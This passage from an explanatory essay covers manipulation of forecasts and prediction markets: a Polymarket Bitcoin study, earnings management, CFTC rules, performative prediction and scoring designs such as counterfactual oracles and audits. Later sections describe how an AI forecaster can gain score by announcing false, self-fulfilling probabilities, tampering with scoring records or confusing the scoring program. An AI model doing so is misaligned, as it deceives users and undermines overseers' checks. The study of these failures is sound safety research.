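| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they identified the manipulators by profit and did not observe intent. The Binance data gives the price, size and direction of each trade but not the trader, so it can't show that these accounts' owners bought or sold the Bitcoin. Some of the more than 240,000 accounts would also have made $2,000 by luck, and lucky accounts would tend to break even in other windows, as these did. Some of the $8.2 million is therefore probably luck. Everyone else's losses are overstated too, because that group excludes the lucky winners. Choosing the accounts using half of the manipulated windows and measuring their profits in the other half would remove this problem.

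The main innocent explanation is hedging. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, so she may buy Bitcoin to protect herself and push up the price without meaning to. Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. When one side is almost certain to win, the contract's value hardly responds to Bitcoin's price, so there is almost nothing to hedge, yet pushes overturned a third of these bets. A hedger would also buy gradually as her exposure grew, but the net flow on Binance was close to zero 85 seconds before the close, and about $1.7 million came in during the last ten seconds.

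The first reply is strongest for bets that are very close to certain. If price changes follow a bell curve, a contract at 99 percent is only about 7 percent as sensitive to Bitcoin's price as one at even odds, but a contract at 90 percent is still 44 percent as sensitive. The timing argument is stronger, because the hedge for a contract that stays near even odds grows towards the close, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the time left. With 85 seconds left, however, a market maker with the same holding would already need a hedge about a third as large as with ten seconds left.

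Ordinary traders can lose even if they never deal with a manipulator. In a model by Dai and colleagues, Bitcoin dealers know that a late purchase may come from someone who has bet on the price, so they raise their prices less in response. After an early fall, a late purchase that would otherwise have returned the price to its starting level now leaves it lower. In their numerical example, an ordinary buyer still pays 50 cents for an "up" contract, but the probability that it pays out is now 0.47.

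### Longer windows and averaged prices

A pushed price can be a changed event or a false record, depending on what the user wants to know. If the user wants to know what traders think Bitcoin is worth, the part of the price change that disappears ten seconds later is a false record.

Checking a second exchange would not reveal the manipulation the way a second thermometer did in Paris, because traders who profit from price differences between exchanges quickly spread a price change from one to the others. Polymarket's settlement price already combined prices from many exchanges, through a service called Chainlink, but was still manipulated. A price from a slightly different time is a more useful check, and a contract can include such prices by settling on an average over time.

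Polymarket made this change in August 2026, after Bloomberg had reported on the first version of the study. From 14 August it settled the five-minute contract on Chainlink's average price over 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change began with 79 days after 14 August. The rule based on profits picked out 921 accounts in the earlier period, which had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. The same accounts made $8,000 in the later period. After large pushes against the favourite, the underdog no longer won more often than it did in normal windows, and Dai and colleagues found no sign that traders had switched to pushing for the whole minute.

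The rule again selected accounts by their earlier profits, which were partly luck, so their profits would have shrunk even without the change. The result about who won doesn't have this weakness. The publicity in July may also have scared off some traders, and the comparison can't fully separate that effect from the effect of the averaging.

A longer window helps for a different reason. In the model, trades arrive one at a time before the final push. With probability $\pi$ a trade comes from someone who knows which way the price should go, and otherwise it is a purchase or sale at random. If the number of trades $n$ is even, a push can change the result only when purchases and sales are exactly balanced, which happens with probability

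$$\binom{n}{n/2}\left(\frac{1-\pi^2}{4}\right)^{n/2}$$

For $\pi = 0.3$ this is 0.46 with two trades, 0.15 with ten and 0.01 with fifty. More trading before the close makes it less likely that one last order will decide the bet.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, launched in October 2025 with the same settlement rule, fits this prediction. Late trading rose by only about 7 percent when that contract settled, with no detectable price effect or reversal. The drop from 50 to 7 percent seems too large to be explained by the longer window alone. If prices move randomly, tripling the window cuts the chance of ending very close to the starting price by only about 42 percent. The fifteen-minute figures also come from earlier months, when traders may not yet have discovered the method.

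Both safeguards have drawbacks. Traders wait longer for a result, and an averaged price is less useful to someone who needs protection against the price at an exact moment. The safeguards also work only if many other people influence the outcome. Neither would have protected a bet on whether an executive said "Web3" during a call, because that outcome can't be averaged and a longer call would only have given him more time to say it.

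### Companies that forecast their own earnings

Many companies publish a forecast of their profits and later report the result. The forecaster runs the business and prepares the accounts, so she can both steer the outcome and tamper with the reported figure. Accounting researchers already distinguish between the two.

In *On the Association between Voluntary Disclosure and Earnings Management* (1999), Ron Kasznik found that managers who had forecast too much profit tended to use accounting adjustments to raise the reported figure towards the forecast. In *Earnings Management through Real Activities Manipulation* (2006), Sugata Roychowdhury found signs that firms altered their operations by offering discounts to increase sales temporarily, producing more than they needed and cutting spending on things like research and advertising. His main evidence concerns firms trying to avoid reporting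 a loss, so it shows how managers can reach a target but not how often they do this to meet their own forecasts.

Suppose a company has forecast a profit of $100 million and is heading for $96 million. It could take $4 million off its estimate of the money customers will fail to pay. Nothing about the business would have changed, so this is tampering, and an auditor who goes through the unpaid bills may discover it. The company could instead postpone $4 million of advertising. Its profit for the year would then really be $100 million, and the auditor would find nothing wrong with the accounts.

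Overproduction is harder to classify. The factory does make more goods, but reported profit rises because the accounts assign part of the factory's fixed costs to the unsold stock. All three methods would mislead investors who want to know how much the company can earn in a normal year.

It is difficult here to compare managers' forecasts with forecasts of outcomes they can't influence. Managers could forecast their industry's total sales, which they can hardly affect, but even honest managers would probably do worse at that because they know their own company better. Roychowdhury instead estimated how much firms in the same industry would normally produce and spend, and looked for firms that departed from this. But unusual spending can have ordinary business reasons, so a departure is weaker evidence than a second reading of a river.

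### Insiders who know and insiders who decide

A manager who forecasts her company's profit knows more than outsiders and can also change the result. In other cases, one person has the knowledge and another has the control. Suppose traders in a prediction market bet on whether a company will release a product by December. An engineer has seen the test results but cannot change the release date, which a manager sets.

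If outsiders think the chance is 60 percent and the engineer knows it is 20 percent, her trades would move the price towards 20 percent. If the price got there, anyone using it as a forecast would have an expected Brier loss of 0.16 instead of 0.32. The engineer may be breaking a duty of confidence, as prosecutors say the Google employee who traded on search data did, but she has not affected the release, whereas the manager can bet on "no" and then postpone it.

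If a market bars both people, it removes the manager's incentive to cause a delay but also loses the engineer's information, and the remaining traders may have no good basis for a price. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, used similar reasoning in a rule it proposed in June 2026, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*. The proposal describes contracts as more likely to harm the public interest if insight is concentrated "in a single individual, for example", or only in people whom the law forbids to trade, and the public can't obtain the information. One example is a contract on where a military attack will take place. Soldiers who know can't lawfully trade, and the other traders may have little information. Such contracts also give outsiders a reason to bribe or pressure the few people who know.

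The CFTC's other example, a referee's calls in a particular game, also involves someone who decides the outcome. Barring referees from trading loses little useful information, because a referee with a bet might make a different call, but barring the engineer could lose more.

A market could bar people who can influence the outcome and let those who only know something about it trade, if they break no duty by doing so. The line would be hard to draw, since the engineer might also be able to slow down a repair. Or the market could let people who decide the outcome hold small positions. If postponing the release would cost the manager a $5,000 bonus and change its probability by 0.5, she would have no reason to postpone it if she held fewer than 10,000 contracts. But the market would have to know what the delay would cost her and make sure that nobody else was trading on her behalf.

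### What US rules require

US law requires exchanges to offer only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The requirement covers steering as well as tampering, but exchanges mostly judge for themselves whether their contracts meet it. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that since 2000 exchanges have been able to list a new contract without prior review by certifying that it meets the rules. Exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025.

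The June proposal dealt with a narrower power, the CFTC's authority to ban contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Under the proposal, the CFTC would count the risk of manipulation, unclear settlement terms and leaks of confidential information as reasons for a ban, and the likelihood that trading would move to less regulated foreign markets as a reason against one.

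The proposal was generally favourable to contracts on the results of sports events. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CFTC would probably reject contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, fights, a single action such as one pitch, or games below college level. One person can often change a single pitch with little effort, so $d$ is large and $c$ is small. Changing the result of a whole game usually takes more people or more effort.

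The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December 2026. It has the same title as the June proposal (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026) and takes effect in 60 days (The Block, *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule*, 2026). The reasoning about a single individual comes from the proposal, and the final rule may differ.

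That reasoning would apply well to a bet on which words an executive will say, since he alone decides. But neither an earnings call nor the price of Bitcoin involves any of the activities on the list. For contracts like these, the main protection is still the general requirement, which the listing exchange is the first to apply.

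## How announcing a prediction can change the outcome

A forecaster with a large audience may be able to change an outcome just by announcing her forecast, without needing physical access to something like a river sluice. If a respected newspaper reports that a bank is about to fail, depositors withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail. The argument for honest reporting under Brier loss assumed that the event's probability $q$ stays the same whatever probability $p$ the forecaster states, but $q$ depends on $p$ when people's reactions to the forecast affect the event.

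### The response function and its fixed points

The *response function* $f$ gives the event's true probability after the forecaster has announced $p$. If nobody reacts, $f$ is a constant. If $f(p) = p$, the announcement is a *fixed point*, which means it is still correct after people react to it.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability of a run becomes

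$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so this function has three fixed points, where the printed chance of a run equals the actual chance. If the newspaper prints 10 percent, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10 percent. Printing 90 percent about the same bank on the same morning would also be correct, so an instruction to be accurate doesn't determine which number to print.

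Some response functions have no fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an event that is certain to happen if the announced probability is below 0.5 and certain not to happen otherwise. A warning can work like this if people take precautions only when the announced probability is high enough. Boeken and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for forecasts of Covid-19 cases. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves. But a fixed point can be missing only if people's reactions change abruptly at some announced probability. If $f$ is continuous, its graph starts at or above the diagonal $f(p) = p$ and ends at or below it, so it has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and a correct public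 forecast exists.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards influence

With $f(p)$ in place of $q$, the expected Brier loss is

$$L(p) = \big(p - f(p)\big)^2 + f(p)\big(1 - f(p)\big)$$

As before, the first term is the penalty for misreporting, and the second shrinks as the event gets closer to certain. But the announcement now affects the second term too, so the forecaster can lower it by accepting some of the first. For the bank, the figures are:

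| Announced probability of a run | True probability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 (fixed point) | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 (fixed point) | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 (fixed point) | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The two most extreme honest announcements, one predicting calm and the other a run, have the same Brier loss, so the loss gives an honest system no reason to prefer a calm bank to a failing one. A system that only minimizes its loss does best by announcing that a run is certain. This announcement is false, and it makes a run more likely than any honest announcement would.

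Other scoring rules have the same problem. Under every strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the event's probability, so its graph curves upwards and is highest at one of the ends. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring fixed point therefore never lies between two others, which rules out 0.6 for the bank under any such rule. An earlier essay from the same project, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, adds that a proper rule can also favour one particular outcome. If the newspaper pays a bonus of 1 whenever a run happens and subtracts the Brier loss, honesty is still the best policy when $q$ is fixed, but an honest forecaster's expected score is $q^2$, so she always wants the run. (This is the mirror image of the penalty on floods in the previous section.)

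### Two fundraising campaigns

Suppose the river town is raising money to repair its bridge, and the forecaster publishes the probability that the campaign will reach its target. People give more readily to a campaign they expect to succeed, and the response function is

$$f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$$

The only fixed point is 0.6, where the expected loss is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. In general, the squared terms cancel and the expected loss from announcing $p$ is $0.3 - 0.1p$, so the forecaster scores best by announcing that success is certain ($p = 1$). This announcement raises the true probability from 0.6 to 0.8 but still overstates it by 0.2. The error adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to her expected loss, while the loss from the remaining uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.16. Her total expected loss is therefore 0.20, which is 0.04 lower than at the fixed point.

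A neighbouring town has a similar campaign, but its donors pay less attention to forecasts:

$$f(p) = 0.5 + 0.2p$$

Here the fixed point is 0.625, with a loss of 0.2344. The loss for any announcement is $0.5 - 0.8p + 0.6p^2$, which is lowest at $p = 0.667$. The true probability is then 0.633 and the loss is 0.2333. The forecaster still has an incentive to exaggerate, but doing so overstates the chance by only 0.033 and lowers the loss by only 0.001.

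The difference comes from a balance that holds for any smooth $f$. At a best announcement strictly between 0 and 1,

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $f'(p)$ is the slope of the response function, or how much the true probability rises for each unit that the announcement rises. The left side measures how inaccurate the announcement is and the right side how much influence is worth. At a fixed point the left side is zero, so a small exaggeration costs almost nothing. It still brings a gain unless the slope is zero or the fixed point is exactly 0.5. In the first town the right side is always 0.05 larger than the left, so the forecaster keeps exaggerating until she reaches 1.

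*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains the incentive by comparing the forecaster to a trader. A forecaster who has announced 0.6 will lose 0.16 if the campaign succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, so she is like a trader who holds contracts on success. The trader may buy a few more contracts at a slight loss if the purchase makes success more likely and raises the value of the trader's existing contracts.

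When announcing a higher probability makes an event less likely, the slope is negative and the distortion reverses. For example, engineers might lower the reservoir in proportion to a flood warning, so that $f(p) = 0.9 - 0.5p$. The honest warning is 0.6, but the best-scoring warning is 0.575, which makes the true probability 0.6125. The forecaster understates the danger because a stronger warning would make the flood less predictable.

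### How far the best report can be from the truth

The two campaigns are not unusual. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point between 0 and 1, there is a response function that has only that fixed point but under which another announcement scores better. The function's slope can even be below 1, so the world dampens the effect of the forecast. They also show that, under mild conditions, if a smooth response function is drawn at random, there is zero probability that the highest-scoring announcement is a fixed point between 0 and 1.

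The same balance limits how inaccurate the announcement can be. Write $G(p)$ for the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability $p$, $g$ for the slope of $G$, and $g'$ for the slope of $g$. If the slope of $f$ never exceeds $L_f$ in size, the best announcement satisfies

$$|p - f(p)| \le L_f \cdot \max_p \left|\frac{g(p)}{g'(p)}\right|$$

For Brier loss this maximum is $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the error is at most $L_f/2$. For the logarithmic score the maximum is about 0.22, so the worst-case error is less than half as large. In the first town the bound is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.2. If the town's fixed point were 0.51 with the same slope of 0.5, the forecaster would still do best by announcing 1, but the true probability would be 0.755, giving an error of 0.245, closer to the bound. If $L_f$ is below 1, the announcement's distance from the fixed point is also at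 most $L_f/(2 - 2L_f)$ for Brier loss.

For yes-or-no events, whoever commissions the forecast can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a different proper scoring rule. One such rule sets $g(p) = e^{Kp}$ with $K = L_f/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error she will accept. But the stakes then become very uneven. With a slope $L_f$ of 0.5 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, $K$ is 50, and a small misstatement is penalized about 4,200 times as heavily near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. An AI system trained on one might learn very little about events with even odds. The rule also does not remove the preference for extreme fixed points.

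With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to $L_f$. A forecast of a yes-or-no event can only be wrong by being too high or too low, and the rule can penalize both. With three outcomes, a forecast can also be wrong along a line on which honest forecasts all earn the same score. Small errors in that direction lower the score very little, and the outcome may respond to them by becoming more predictable, which raises the score.

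To see how large the errors typically are, the researchers drew 1,000 random linear response functions for events with five possible outcomes and computed the best report under the Brier rule. In the 948 runs that finished in time, the average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. The size of the error depended more on where the fixed point lay than on how strong the influence was. The regression line reported by Oesterheld and colleagues implies an average influence of about 0.56, slightly stronger than in the first town. These figures describe simulated functions and aren't evidence of how strongly real audiences react.

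### Optimal and stable predictions

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two meanings of a good prediction in such cases. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss once each model's own effect on the data is counted. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it has itself produced:

$$\theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)), \qquad \theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}}))$$

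The optimal model uses its influence on the outcomes, while the stable model takes the present outcomes as given and fits them as well as possible. When the prediction is a single probability scored by a strictly proper rule, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points. In the first town, the stable announcement is 0.6 and the optimal one is 1. The second town's campaign is a version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. There, the stable announcement is 0.625 and the optimal one is 0.667. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in general neither property implies the other.

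Retraining tends to lead to a stable prediction. A developer publishes a forecast, collects the outcomes, fits a new forecast to them and repeats. With unlimited data, each new forecast is $f$ applied to the last one. In the first town, a forecaster who starts at 0.3 moves to 0.45, then 0.525, then 0.5625, halving the distance to 0.6 each time. In the second town, the distance shrinks to a fifth each round. This procedure never compares how different announcements would affect the donors, so the developer doesn't learn from it that announcing 1 scores better.

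Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data don't react too strongly to the model. For Brier loss on a single event, the condition is that the slope of $f$ stays below 1 in absolute value. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, if an event happens only when the announced probability is below 0.5, a forecaster who retrains after each outcome would alternate between 0 and 1 and be completely wrong every time. The optimal announcement is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, although the event then certainly doesn't happen.

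The bank's response function is also too steep in places. If the newspaper's first forecast is 0.5, its next is 0.476, and later ones fall towards 0.1. If the first is 0.7, the next is 0.718, and later ones rise towards 0.9. A forecast at the middle fixed point would be correct, but after the slightest error, retraining moves the forecasts further away from it. The first forecast therefore determines whether the bank ends up with a 10 or a 90 percent chance of a run, even though nobody was trying to influence depositors.

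In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods for minimising the performative risk directly. Minimising this risk makes sense if the loss measures what the developer cares about, such as money lost on bad loans. But if the loss measures only forecast accuracy, the same methods would teach the forecaster in the first town to announce 1.

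### Medical predictions that come true because doctors act on them

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how a model can stay accurate while patients die because of it. In their example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited.

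Some invented numbers show the effect on accuracy. Half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and the model predicts 70 percent survival for them and 40 percent for the others, which was correct while everyone received treatment. Without treatment, survival with a fast-growing tumour is 20 percent. "Ranking" is again the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a patient who survived than to one who didn't, with ties counted as half:

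| Treatment policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Ranking | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 40% | 0.65 | 0.225 |
| Slow-growing only | 70% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.205 |

Both accuracy figures improve, although a fifth of the patients with fast-growing tumours now die within six months when they would otherwise have survived. The model's predicted survival rate of 40 percent is now 20 points too high, but these patients' deaths have become more predictable, which improves the figures more than the error worsens them. If the hospital retrained the model, it would predict 20 percent and the loss would fall to 0.185. That prediction would be stable and match the actual survival rate, but the patients would still get no treatment.

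Using a helpful model can also lower its score. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them an effective drug they would not otherwise have had, fewer of them have heart attacks and the model's ranking of patients by risk becomes less accurate. A hospital that withdrew the model because its accuracy fell would lose a useful tool. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions. If a predicted risk of 40 percent was correct for a group before doctors used the model and is still correct afterward, using the model has not changed that group's outcomes.

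These results are theoretical, and their proofs assume a single yes-or-no patient feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In numerical experiments with plausible treatment effects, the ranking scores of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Doctors use predictions in the way the example requires. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. This doesn't show that those scores have harmed anyone. To find out, a hospital has to compare the survival of patients treated with and without the scores, preferably in a randomised trial.

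### House prices that follow the estimate

Housing market data show that published predictions change outcomes. The US property website Zillow publishes a price estimate, the Zestimate, that both buyers and sellers can look up. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) compares homes whose estimate was too high with similar homes whose estimate was too low. Owners of the overestimated homes asked for 1.4 percent more. Even after adjusting for the asking price, these homes sold for 1.2 percent more, and they sold four days sooner.

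Even after matching, a home with a high estimate may have had a good feature that buyers noticed and the researchers didn't. Changes to the estimate that have nothing to do with the home are better evidence, and two other studies use them. Yu (2020) analysed 120,482 sales around Philadelphia and found that sale prices respond to such changes. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* uses Zillow's updates to its algorithm and finds that both asking and selling prices respond.

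The first study puts the market's reliance on the estimate at between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the area. If this number is the slope of a response function, 0.5 would mean that an estimate $10,000 too high raises the sale price by $5,000. Comparing the estimate with the sale price would then show an error of only $5,000, so the estimate would look twice as accurate as it was. An error should also fade if Zillow feeds the sale price back into its estimates, because each round passes on at most half of it. Disturbances also die out in the simulations in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*

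Squared error on a price doesn't reward extreme predictions the way Brier loss on a yes-or-no event does. An event becomes less uncertain as its probability approaches 0 or 1, but a house price doesn't necessarily become more predictable as it rises. If the spread of sale prices stays the same whatever Zillow publishes, the fixed point has the lowest expected error.

### Accidental and rewarded influence

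Zillow's estimate and the radiotherapy model are examples of accidental influence, where predictions change outcomes but nobody chose them for that purpose. A forecaster is rewarded for influence if her score counts the effect of her announcement and she can take that effect into account when choosing what to announce. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* examines predictors optimised only to match the outcome, not to affect it. These predictors end at a fixed point that depends on where they started and on details of the procedure. Accidental influence can still do great damage, as in the bank and hospital examples, but it doesn't consistently lead to the most predictable outcome.

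A forecaster also won't necessarily discover that influence is rewarded. If she understands how donors react, she can calculate the best announcement. If she has to learn by trial and error, she would need about 830 forecasts of each kind to detect the first town's gain of 0.04, and about 290,000 to detect the second town's gain of 0.001, by the same sample-size formula as before. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether training AI systems produces such behaviour.

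Comparing published with sealed forecasts shows whether announcements change outcomes, but not whether the forecaster chose them for their effect. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes to detect the effect by intervening on the predictions, which has the same limitation. Calibration gives a better clue. A forecaster who exploits self-fulfilling announcements will be overconfident. In the first town, for example, she announces 1 and the campaign succeeds 80 percent of the time. Ordinary overconfidence looks the same, but it should also appear in her sealed forecasts. If the event has several fixed points and she announces the most extreme one, she is perfectly calibrated and this clue disappears. An investigator would then have to check across many such events whether she ends up at the extreme fixed point more often than her starting forecasts would explain.

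## Scoring methods that remove the reward for influence

A forecaster lowers her expected Brier loss when her announcement makes the outcome more certain, because this shrinks the loss's uncertainty term, $q(1-q)$. Researchers have proposed scores that prevent the announcement from affecting this term, or that cancel or outweigh it. All of them have drawbacks for the user, and most do little about a forecaster who can also change the outcome by opening a sluice or change the record by editing a log.

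### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A town that needs its forecasts can't seal all of them, but it can seal a few at random and score only those. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* works like this:

1. The user asks about a quantity $F$, and the oracle gives an answer $o$.
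2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer.
3. Usually there is no erasure. The oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then does the user read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. A program stores it, waits for the outcome, looks the outcome up in a source fixed in advance, and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule $S$.

Write $E$ for an erasure, and let $I_E$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

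$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so its best answer is $o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ if nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't affect $F$, so the oracle can't increase its reward by wording the answer to influence people.

Suppose a website publishes an oracle's forecasts for 10,000 fundraising campaigns like the first town's in the previous section, and erases 1 percent of the forecasts at random. A campaign with a published forecast of $p$ succeeds with probability $0.3 + 0.5p$. Assume that a campaign without a forecast succeeds with probability 0.5. The oracle's expected Brier loss per question is then

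$$0.01 \times \left[(p-0.5)^2 + 0.25\right] + 0.99 \times 0$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 0.5$. Announcing 1, which scored best when every published forecast counted, now doubles the loss from 0.0025 to 0.005. The 9,900 campaigns with a published forecast of 0.5 succeed 55 percent of the time, so the forecast readers see is 5 points too low. A forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of her published forecasts would have overstated the chance by 20 points.

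Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a similar simulation with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If the public saw it, a company made 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6, and the only published prediction that would have come true for it was 10.5. The network learned only from cases where the prediction was erased before anyone saw it. Its error on those cases fell to zero, but its published predictions were still wrong because companies made 30 percent more than predicted. That implies a mean squared error of about 19 on published predictions, or a typical miss of about 4.4.

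The oracle's answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, so it is useful only if the user wants to know about that world. For warnings, the user often does. If a flood has a 90 percent chance when engineers do nothing, the oracle gives 0.9, and the engineers lower the reservoir to make the flood less likely. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about future risks in general, where users want the prediction to prompt action that prevents the predicted outcome. The method is less suited to questions about the user's own plans, such as Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of whether a medical treatment will work. That answer is informative only if someone also tests the treatment when the answer is erased and nobody has read it.

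### What erasure leaves in place

Erasing forecasts doesn't stop a forecaster from tampering with the recorded outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rourke make it a condition that nobody can manipulate the automated scoring, and they assume that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. An oracle that could edit the results of the 100 campaigns whose forecasts were erased could lower its loss on each from an expected 0.25 to 0. A human forecaster with access to the campaigns' accounts would also have a motive to tamper, and it would be stronger than before. To give her the same reason to work hard as when every forecast counted, the website would have to pay 100 times as much per scored forecast, which would also make each false record worth 100 times as much to her. However, the website would have only 100 outcomes to re-measure instead of 10,000, so it could check every one.

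The scoring program also reads the erased answer. An oracle that can write free text might include something that makes the program malfunction, which is a reason to accept only a number.

Low erasure rates make learning slow. At 1 percent, collecting 500 scored answers takes about 50,000 questions. The website also cannot use the erased forecasts, and it must not ask another oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle predicted that second query, it would forecast what happens when people read the second oracle's answer.

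The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose two websites run separate oracles on the same campaigns and make separate random draws. When the first site erases a forecast, donors can nearly always still read the second site's forecast $p_2$, so the first oracle learns to predict $0.3 + 0.5p_2$, and the second likewise learns to predict $0.3 + 0.5p_1$. Both end up close to the fixed point of 0.6, and in the bank example both could predict a 90 percent chance of a run. The sites can prevent this by using the same draw, but competitors may not agree to share one.

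According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an oracle's safety depends partly on such interactions, the exact counterfactual, and how the trained model represents that counterfactual internally. For example, if a model can tell in advance which answers the program will erase, its training doesn't determine how it answers the others.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the AI system uses for planning, so the user loses no real answers. But the model's predictions of what happens after an erasure have to be accurate, and there are no real erasures to correct them.

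Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose an oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers known to be safe. This limits how much harm an answer can do, but the user reads every scored answer, so the oracle can still raise its score by naming a share whose price will rise because of the oracle's answer.

### Audits and a fixed salary

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, keeps every forecast public and adds an audit. If an institution has misreported an economic figure, for instance, an investigator could subpoena its documents. Let $q$ be the event's probability before the announcement, and suppose the announcement $p$ moves it to

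$$f(p) = \alpha p + (1-\alpha) q$$

The forecaster pays a penalty $c$ if she fails an audit, and she is more likely to fail the further $p$ is from $q$. If the chance of failing is $(p-q)^2$, her expected total loss under the Brier rule is

$$\big(p-f(p)\big)^2 + f(p)\big(1-f(p)\big) + c\,(p-q)^2$$

Chan proves that no penalty, however large, makes honesty exactly optimal under a strictly proper scoring rule, unless $q$ is 0, 0.5 or 1. When $c$ is above $2\alpha - 1$, the best announcement under the Brier rule is

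$$p = q + \frac{\alpha(2q-1)}{2c + 2 - 4\alpha}$$

or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

The first town's campaign fits this model with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$, so the best announcement is $0.6 + 0.05/c$. With a penalty of 1, the size of the worst possible Brier loss, the forecaster announces 0.65. She announces 0.61 with a penalty of 5 and 0.601 with a penalty of 50. Exaggerating by a small amount $\epsilon$ gains her about $0.1\epsilon$, and the penalty subtracts $c\epsilon^2$. Some exaggeration therefore always benefits her, but a large penalty makes it too small to matter, so the proof is less of a problem for audits than it sounds.

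Honesty becomes exactly optimal if the user stops scoring accuracy. Chan's rule pays the forecaster a constant amount $k$ whatever happens, minus the expected audit penalty for lying. Since the outcome no longer affects her pay, she also has no financial reason to open a sluice or edit the gauge log, and her remaining incentive is to deceive the auditor.

This method is limited by what the auditor knows. If the auditor knew $q$, the user could ask the auditor instead of the forecaster. In practice, an auditor might compare the published forecast with the forecaster's notes and emails, which show what she believed, but Chan concedes that a false forecast can look as plausible as a true one. It is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an AI system. A fixed salary also gives the forecaster no reason to learn more about the event, so an honest forecaster who knows little earns as much as one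 with an excellent rainfall model.

In Chan's model, "honest" also has the unusual meaning of stating the probability from before the announcement, even if the announcement then changes it. In a second version of the model, an extreme forecast pulls the event towards even odds, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home on election day. If a candidate has a 90 percent chance of winning and the forecaster announces 90 percent, the chance falls to 64 percent, yet any other announcement would count as a lie.

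### One forecast for each action

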